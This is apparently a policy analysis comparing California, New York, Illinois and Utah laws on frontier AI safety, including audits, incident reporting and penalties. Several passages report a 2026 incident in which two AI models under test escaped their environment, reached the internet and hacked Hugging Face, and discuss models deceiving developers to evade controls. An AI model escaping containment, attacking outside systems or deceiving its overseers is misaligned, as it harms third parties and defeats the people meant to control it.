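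A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reports are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must file the same incident reports, but the law sets no fine if they don't. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks or making misleading statements about them. A large developer that includes a voluntary promise from before 2026 in its framework therefore risks a fine if it breaks that promise.

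The law also lets developers report incidents under federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California will treat that as compliance, but breaking the federal standard will also violate the California law. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could give up direct reporting in exchange for a single national system. The arrangement doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports.

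### What the second law left out

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban; developer describes how it decides |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report published | None; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
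| Officer's statement | Yearly, signed by a senior officer | No requirement |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Unredacted documents | Attorney general can see the protocol and audit report on request | Developer must keep them for five years |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
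| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 blocked its yearly audit requirement, and the legislature later cut an outside audit from SB 53, as CSIS noted. Employees outside the narrow group in the table still have California's general whistleblower protections.

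SB 53 also contains duties that SB 1047 did not, all of them about providing information. SB 1047 did not require a public report for each new model, and its yearly statement of compliance went to the attorney general. It restricted internal use of risky models but did not require regular summaries about that use.

### The Hugging Face attack

A case in July 2026 showed how much the definitions matter. Two models that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment escaped, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21.

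SB 53 didn't clearly require a report of the attack. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and accounts of the attack describe no deaths or injuries. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage would have to be far greater. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models may have done this, but a company could dispute almost every part of that definition.

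SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but no one had to be hurt. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the attack, and on October 1 he served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

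On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, which is close to what SB 53 bans as misleading statements. But the older laws allow broader remedies than SB 53, which provides only for the capped penalty. He is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

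The suit suggests that SB 53's own penalties are too small to be the state's main tool against a company of OpenAI's size. The law may still be useful, because it states that its duties add to those under other laws, and a published framework gives an attorney general specific promises to compare with what a company did.

### Auditors without a duty to audit

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, governs audits that check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Anyone who performs these audits must register with the Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

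SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a higher, voluntary tier of oversight through audits. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers have a reason to pay for an audit because, if someone sues them over harm from their model, a court can treat the audit as relevant to the case but not conclusive.

Neither of the 2026 laws requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. SB 1047 would have required audits and set rules for them, while the 2026 laws only set rules. Bauer-Kahan defended the laws by saying industry can't be trusted "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, whose headline overstates the laws by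 saying they require audits. Senator McNerney's office describes SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel.

### Newsom returns to ideas he vetoed

Nine days later, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose tougher rules. He asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, outside evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks of safety frameworks, and wider incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the order's ideas came from the bill he had vetoed. The order also sped up the auditor laws. The state must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California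 Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The agencies consulted four outside experts, among them Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and published their report in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the proposals. Licensed auditors would test models, and the state might choose which auditor examines which company. This responds to a problem described by Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR, who told the state Senate that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the labs. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and show that they can shut down their models. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

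Some of the proposals go beyond SB 1047. One would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, though the developer could challenge the order in court (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Another would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, or "recursive self-improvement" (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

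None of this is law yet. Legislators return on December 7 and would have to pass a bill, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom.

### Did competition shrink the law?

SB 53 is clearly weaker than SB 1047, and Newsom's stated objections explain only part of the difference. He had criticized SB 1047's threshold for ignoring small models and the way companies use AI. SB 53 still uses the 10^26 threshold, limits the heaviest duties to companies with large revenues, and does not take into account whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, although the working group had also recommended looking at more than computing power. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller models might need a law later, and it told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

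His other complaint, that the standards were too stringent, fits the result much better. A crude threshold does less harm when the companies above it mainly have to publish documents. There is also a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. In 2024 developers and regulators had no settled way to tell when a model posed an "unreasonable risk", and SB 1047 would have left courts to decide after something went wrong. Reports on each model could provide evidence for a stricter standard. But this doesn't justify dropping the audit, because someone has to check whether the evidence is accurate, and the working group wanted outside assessment too.

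The texts are evidence of dilution, but a race to the bottom also requires fear that the industry will move elsewhere. OpenAI and Lofgren openly raised that fear. Newsom praised California's lead and worried about innovation, which may have been a polite way of expressing the same fear, but he named no rival. Companies can weaken a law by lobbying at home even if they don't intend to move, and some had other reasons to prefer disclosure.

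Events since then give little support to the relocation warnings. The California Governor's Office (2026) counted 33 of the top 50 private AI companies in the state in May 2026, compared with Newsom's 32 of 50 in 2024, although the two lists may not use the same criteria. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, far more than all other states combined. These figures show that a much lighter law did not drive the industry out, but they can't show what SB 1047 would have done, because it never took effect.

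Half of that money went to projects connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore had more to lose from companies leaving in 2026 than in 2024. Yet the attorney general sued one of the two companies, and the governor proposed powers that the bill he vetoed did not contain. This suggests that fear of companies leaving was not the main influence on the state's policy, since it should have made the state more cautious.

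## New York: the RAISE Act rewritten to match California

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and both houses passed an amended version in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature replace it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement closely follows California's SB 53 and is weaker than the June version, so the change can be read as New York adopting California's law or as giving up a stronger one of its own.

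### A bill much like the one Newsom vetoed

Gounardes introduced his bill before SB 53 became law, and it resembles SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It would also have given contractors and unpaid advisers the same protection from retaliation as employees. SB 1047 contained versions of all these duties, plus a shutdown requirement that the New York bill left out.

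The bill that both houses passed on June 12 no longer contained the audit requirement or the protection for employees. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York first passed an audit requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations. But the New York State Senate's June text has no audit clause. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that asked Hochul to veto the bill, also lists the lack of mandatory audits among the similarities between the two states' bills in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The legislature therefore dropped the audit before California had a law to copy and six months before the governor proposed her rewrite.

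The legislature also changed the maximum fines. The March text set them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. The June text set them at $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same for a developer that has spent $200 million. For one that has spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

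The ban on risky models remained. It also covered much of a developer's own use of its models, because the June text defined "deploy" to include any use except training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

### California's text replaces New York's

The Senate had passed the bill almost unanimously, according to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the bill formally reached Hochul only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). By then SB 53 had been law for two months. If Hochul had faced the decision in the summer, she would have had no California statute to offer instead.

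A New York governor can send legislators a marked-up copy of a bill, called a redline, and negotiate over it before deciding whether to sign. On December 9, Hochul sent back a redline that replaced the entire bill with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The redline gave developers 15 days to report an incident and capped fines at $1 million, David Dayen wrote in *The American Prospect*. Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had wanted a stronger law than California's. Neither side would compromise at first, and a veto seemed likely, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

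Parts of the industry had asked for New York's law to match California's. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, said that similar laws in the two states would create "a national standard". Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000 for her. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Her redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of New York's wording to California's, but Hochul struck out that wording too.

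Governor Hochul and the legislature settled the dispute with a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature then passes the agreed changes as a separate bill (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Hochul's approval message said that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it "on the basis of this agreement" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

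The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so New York may technically have banned the release of unreasonably risky models for about a week.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the June text entirely. Its opening findings show that the replacement came from California's law, which lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for Californians. New York's findings list the same benefit for New Yorkers.

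### The three texts compared

These entries come from the June text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's amendment.

| | New York, June 2025 | California SB 53 | New York, final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
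| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | Not required; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours after learning of an incident or having reason to believe in one | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after finding an incident or having reason to believe in one; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
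| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million; court orders also available | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks | No provision |
| Supervising office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

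The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Under the June text, a developer that had spent $300 million on training but had annual revenue of $50 million would have had every duty. Under the final act, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer, which carry no fines, as in California. California's legislature said in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company with little revenue can still be at the frontier.

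The June text also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping this clause "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models this way. But the June text applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models, so it would not have covered a company that had only distilled one model for $10 million.

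The rewrite added some duties as well. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, which the June text required only of large ones. Each new model needs a transparency report, and large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. As in California, the added duties concern information, and the largest provision removed is the limit on what a developer may release.

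### Did California pull New York up or down?

*The new frontier*, by David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, calls New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", a variant of the term California effect. The evidence that New York copied California is unusually good. New York had no law on frontier AI when 2025 began, and it now has one that repeats most of California's text, even its opening findings. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final act, and both said that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy.

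In Vogel's account, though, a strict market leads laxer ones to tighten their rules. New York instead weakened the bill its legislature had passed in June, which was stricter than California's law. Matching California cut the bill's largest fines by 90% and removed its release ban.

Whether SB 53 strengthened or weakened regulation in New York depends on what Hochul would have done without it. She might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom vetoed a similar bill, in which case SB 53 gave New York a law it would not otherwise have had. Or she might have negotiated the June text clause by clause and kept more of it. She probably would not have signed it unchanged, because she complained that it was not specific enough. Her complaint was fair. The June text required "appropriate safeguards" without defining them, and CCIA had made the same objection. California's list of ten topics for a safety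 framework is more precise. But the objection doesn't explain why the penalties also fell, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one. SB 53 probably made a New York law more likely but also weaker than it might have been.

Hochul's choice looks more like Magnuson's race to the middle, in which states copy an established rule partly to keep Congress from stepping in, than a race to the bottom in the usual sense. She matched the strictest state law then in force instead of undercutting it, and she didn't say that she feared losing companies to other states. CCIA warned that the June bill would force some projects to "shut down or move out of state", but the bill applied to models deployed or operating in New York, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its offices. The federal threat was close, since Hochul sent her redline two days before President Trump signed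 an executive order against state AI laws. Dayen argues that a weaker New York law could make such orders unnecessary, because the industry would already have what it wanted from the states.

A New York law matters even if it copies SB 53, because New York's attorney general can't enforce SB 53, and New York would still have its own rules if California repealed its law or a court struck it down. One of Lapowsky's sources saw less value in a second law, finding little difference between signing a copy of SB 53 and vetoing the bill, since the largest developers already had to comply in California.

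### What New York added to California's text

Legislators won back several points before Hochul signed, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The best known is the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. A company that must investigate within three days for New York has little use for California's extra time, so New York's deadline may in practice determine how quickly companies investigate incidents for both states.

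However, the shorter deadline applies to far fewer events than the June text covered. The June text defined incidents much as SB 1047 had, and an event could count even if no one was hurt. The final act uses California's narrower definition, so it wouldn't clearly have required a report of the Hugging Face attack either.

California requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, which is true of the topics. New York's attorney general could still argue that a vague framework complies with California's law but violates New York's. No court has had the chance to rule on that.

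The new office gives New York more control over how developers comply. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

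Both states can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, but New York closed a gap in California's law by requiring the developer to send the state a copy of each report. A large developer also needs the New York office's agreement to summarize its internal risks less often than every three months, while in California it only has to propose a reasonable schedule.

### A minimum or a target?

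Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which one of them called a floor, would become a ceiling. After the RAISE Act was signed, Bores said that New York had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". He was right about deadlines, detail, repeat fines and supervision. But New York's law doesn't fully treat SB 53 as a floor, because it lacks one of SB 53's main protections, the one for whistleblowers. New York's legislature had already dropped that protection by June, and the rewrite to match California did not restore it.

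SB 53 worked more like a target for New York's law. Because Hochul opened with California's text, legislators had to win each addition, whereas she would have had to win each cut if they had started from the June bill. Most of their additions make one of California's duties faster, more detailed or easier to supervise. The final law omits the features that would have made it different in kind, such as the release ban and coverage based on spending. California had also weakened its own approach before New York copied it, so New York adopted a compromise that its legislators had no part in.

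New York can still move further from California without new legislation. The New York State Senate's final text lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Because the office's rules must implement the act, it could ask developers for more information but probably could not restore the ban on releasing risky models.

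## Illinois: a third law that adds yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, but from 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The California and New York legislatures both removed an outside audit requirement from their frontier AI bills before passing them. No other state requires these audits, which makes SB 315 the clearest case of a later state going beyond the first state's law.

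### A quick passage

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the AI text on May 11, 2026, as an amendment to a bill that had been idle for a year. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that all five senators who voted no were Republicans. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

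Senator Bill Cunningham said the sponsors acted partly because "two other big states have passed pretty meaningful AI regulation", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. Illinois also risked less than California by being strict, since most leading AI companies are in California.

### What Illinois took and what it added

The Illinois entries below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

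| Provision | Rule in Illinois | Closest earlier law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | California and New York |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | California and New York |
| Framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | California |
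| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks | California |
| Incident reports | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | New York |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Renewed every year | New York, where developers renew every two years |
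| Risk summaries in transparency reports | Must be machine-readable | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | None in force; SB 1047 would have required one |

Where the two earlier laws differ, Illinois mostly took the stricter rule. (The enacted deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, not the 15 days CSIS lists.) But it didn't adopt New York's "in detail" wording for the framework. It also kept California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack wouldn't clearly have triggered a report in Illinois either. Like the other two laws, SB 315 doesn't limit what a developer may release.

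All three states let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that in Illinois, a federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, although the Illinois audit doesn't. A federal law that didn't require these audits would therefore leave the Illinois audit in place unless Congress expressly overrode it.

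Pritzker has asked Congress to build on state laws rather than override them, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. SB 315 itself imposes ceiling preemption within Illinois by barring cities from regulating frontier models.

### When the duties begin

News reports disagree about the dates and the damage threshold. Dougherty gives January 1, 2028, as the start of the whole law and $1 million as the threshold for catastrophic damage, which is actually $1 billion. CBS News also gets the threshold wrong. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports and whistleblower protection, while Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists the audits among the changes taking effect in January 2027. The statute phases in the duties as follows.

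| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the ban on misleading statements |
| January 1, 2028 | Published frameworks and yearly audits for large developers; a company that becomes "large" later has 90 days before the audit duty applies |
| January 1, 2029 | The state's first yearly report, with anonymized information about incidents |

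The later date for frameworks makes little difference because California already requires the same companies to publish them. The delay matters more for the audits. Lawmakers moved the date from 2027 to 2028 in late amendments, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). The amendments responded to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

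### What the auditor checks

The audit covers one section of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor would not directly check whether a company reported an incident on time. But if the company's framework includes a procedure for handling incidents, the auditor can check whether the company followed it.

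Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", but the statute requires less. The auditor must assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and the act doesn't require any testing of the models.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. These rules exclude the worst conflicts of interest, but auditors could still feel a subtle pressure to stay on good terms with the labs, which Rif Saurous of METR described to California's senators.

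The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require it to read everything on site and may forbid it to take notes or copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

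State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted report. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full one on request. Illinois officials will therefore depend on the auditor's judgment about material they may never see.

A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the audit requirement covers. The act sets no penalty for a bad audit result. But the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, and a signed audit report listing the company's deviations would be useful evidence.

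### Can anyone audit AI safety yet?

The audit was the most disputed part of the bill. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. The amendments added rules on qualifications, and Curran later signed on as a sponsor. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected; its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear guardrails.

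The final text requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial accounting has well-defined standards of this kind, but AI safety has few so far.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, and that a working group of lawmakers had looked into it. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which supports the law, also compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. Neither reply addresses what standard the auditors would apply, and even the supply of auditors is uncertain. Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate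 Frontier AI* (2026) that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no audit experience or may be too close to the developers.

Under two California laws of September 2026, an auditor registering with the state must describe its operating procedure and refer to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the federal standards institute NIST, according to Mondaq. California doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, while Illinois does but has no comparable rules for auditors. A developer looking for an auditor with "demonstrated competence" could reasonably choose one that California has approved, although SB 315 doesn't mention California's scheme.

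TechNet's objection is weaker because auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor can compare the test records with the release dates without a national standard. But if the company promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and the objection applies.

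Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, helped shape the bill and sees this narrow question as its main limit. He told Dougherty that a company can write a plan, carry out every step, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. That would require judgments that TechNet says auditors aren't equipped to make. The Illinois audit is feasible now largely because the company decides whether its own plan is adequate.

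Yearly audits could also encourage companies to write vaguer plans, because an auditor can more easily find a breach of a specific promise. The duty to publish and justify changes, which matches California's, would expose a company that weakened an existing promise, but not a company whose promises were vague from the start.

Didech defended the audits in November by arguing that companies both write their plans and decide whether the plans are sufficient. That is a good argument for outside review, but the audits he sponsored check only whether companies follow their plans. Megan Stokes of CCIA, the trade group that opposed New York's June bill, worries that people will treat an audit as a "seal of approval" when it doesn't examine what they think it does. Descriptions of the law already in circulation suggest she is right to worry.

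### Do three states make a national standard?

Supporters presented SB 315 as the third part of a "de facto national standard". Cunningham said in May that California, New York and Illinois together "will cover about 40% of the AI market in the United States". Dougherty attributes the same estimate to lawmakers and notes that the three states have only about 20% of the population. Neither Cunningham nor Dougherty defines the market or gives a source or method for the figure.

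If both percentages are right, the three states account for about 2.7 times as much of the AI market per person as the rest of the country. That would be surprising if "market" means customers, but more plausible if it means AI companies or investment, because so many of the companies are in California. A count of companies would not measure the laws' reach, though, because the laws apply to developers that offer their models in a state, wherever their offices are.

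The argument does not depend on the figure. Unlike a cleaner car, a safety framework costs nothing extra to supply in other states, so even a small share is enough if developers won't give up those customers. Crowell & Moring argues that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means practically every major developer in the world.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, also reaches the conclusion without using the 40% figure. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR. The GDPR comparison is weaker, because companies only partly extended the GDPR beyond where it legally applies.

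For the duties that all three states share, Illinois mainly adds another attorney general who can enforce them. Only Illinois requires an audit, so a developer could in principle avoid it by giving up Illinois rather than 40% of the country. But if the large developers stay, one audit will have wide effects, because the framework must apply to all of a developer's frontier models, whether or not it offers them in Illinois, and anyone anywhere can read the published report.

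Some in the industry had wanted three identical laws. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pursuing a national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies, complained that the audit broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework" and called it an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. The audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though Kudon expects growing companies to reach that threshold more easily in future.

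His complaint about uniformity is accurate, but the audit adds a duty without contradicting any in the other states, so a developer that follows the strictest rule on each point complies with all three laws. The patchwork that companies fear would be a bigger problem if one state required what another forbade. Latham & Watkins expects developers' existing compliance programs to need only modest adjustments before 2028.

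Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab worries more that a shared standard could last too long. He called SB 315 a positive development but a low baseline, and asked whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or become fixed "as the long-term norm". Illinois did at least go beyond the California text by adding yearly audits.

### What will be known before 2028

From 2027 the state will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. This will show which companies accept that the law applies to them. If a large developer withdrew its models from Illinois, that would be strong evidence of regulatory arbitrage. Incident reports will stay confidential, but the first anonymized information from them is due by January 2029.

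Developers will also have to start choosing auditors in 2027, so any shortage of auditors should show before the audit duty begins. Lawmakers may be pressed to postpone the duty again, and Congress could still override it. It will take longer to learn how strict the audits are and whether they change what developers do. The act sets no deadline in 2028 for finishing the first audit, and developers have 30 days to publish after they receive the report, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

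An audit published in 2027 would be weak evidence that Illinois had changed a company's behavior, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that asks them to use independent external audits. Evidence from 2028 onward will be clearer if the audits cover the points the Illinois law lists, such as a company's internal controls and every material deviation from its framework.

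## Utah, Colorado and Connecticut: state bills under federal and industry pressure

While Illinois was building on California's law, three other states did less. Utah's House set aside a frontier AI bill that the White House opposed. Colorado replaced a broad 2024 law on automated decisions weeks before it was due to take effect. Connecticut passed a long AI law that places few requirements on frontier developers. All three outcomes could reflect a race to the bottom, pressure from Washington or industry lobbying.

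### What Utah's bill would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The committee's version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), adopted SB 53's thresholds and most of its duties, including the published safety plan and regular reports on internal use of models.

On several points Fiefia's version was stricter than the original.

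| | California SB 53 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Covers ten similar topics "in detail" |
| Child protection plan | None | Required for chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least 1 million monthly users |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if someone dies or is hurt | Reportable even if no one is hurt |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is hurt | Also reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
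| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | All employees of a frontier developer |

The bill was looser toward smaller frontier developers, which would not have had to report incidents. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article that criticizes the White House, identifies child safety as the bill's main addition to SB 53. But the wider definition of an incident might have mattered sooner. HB 286 would have taken effect on May 6, 2026, two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Under Utah's wording, OpenAI could not have avoided reporting the attack just because no one was hurt, but it could still have argued that the attack didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

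### How the bill died

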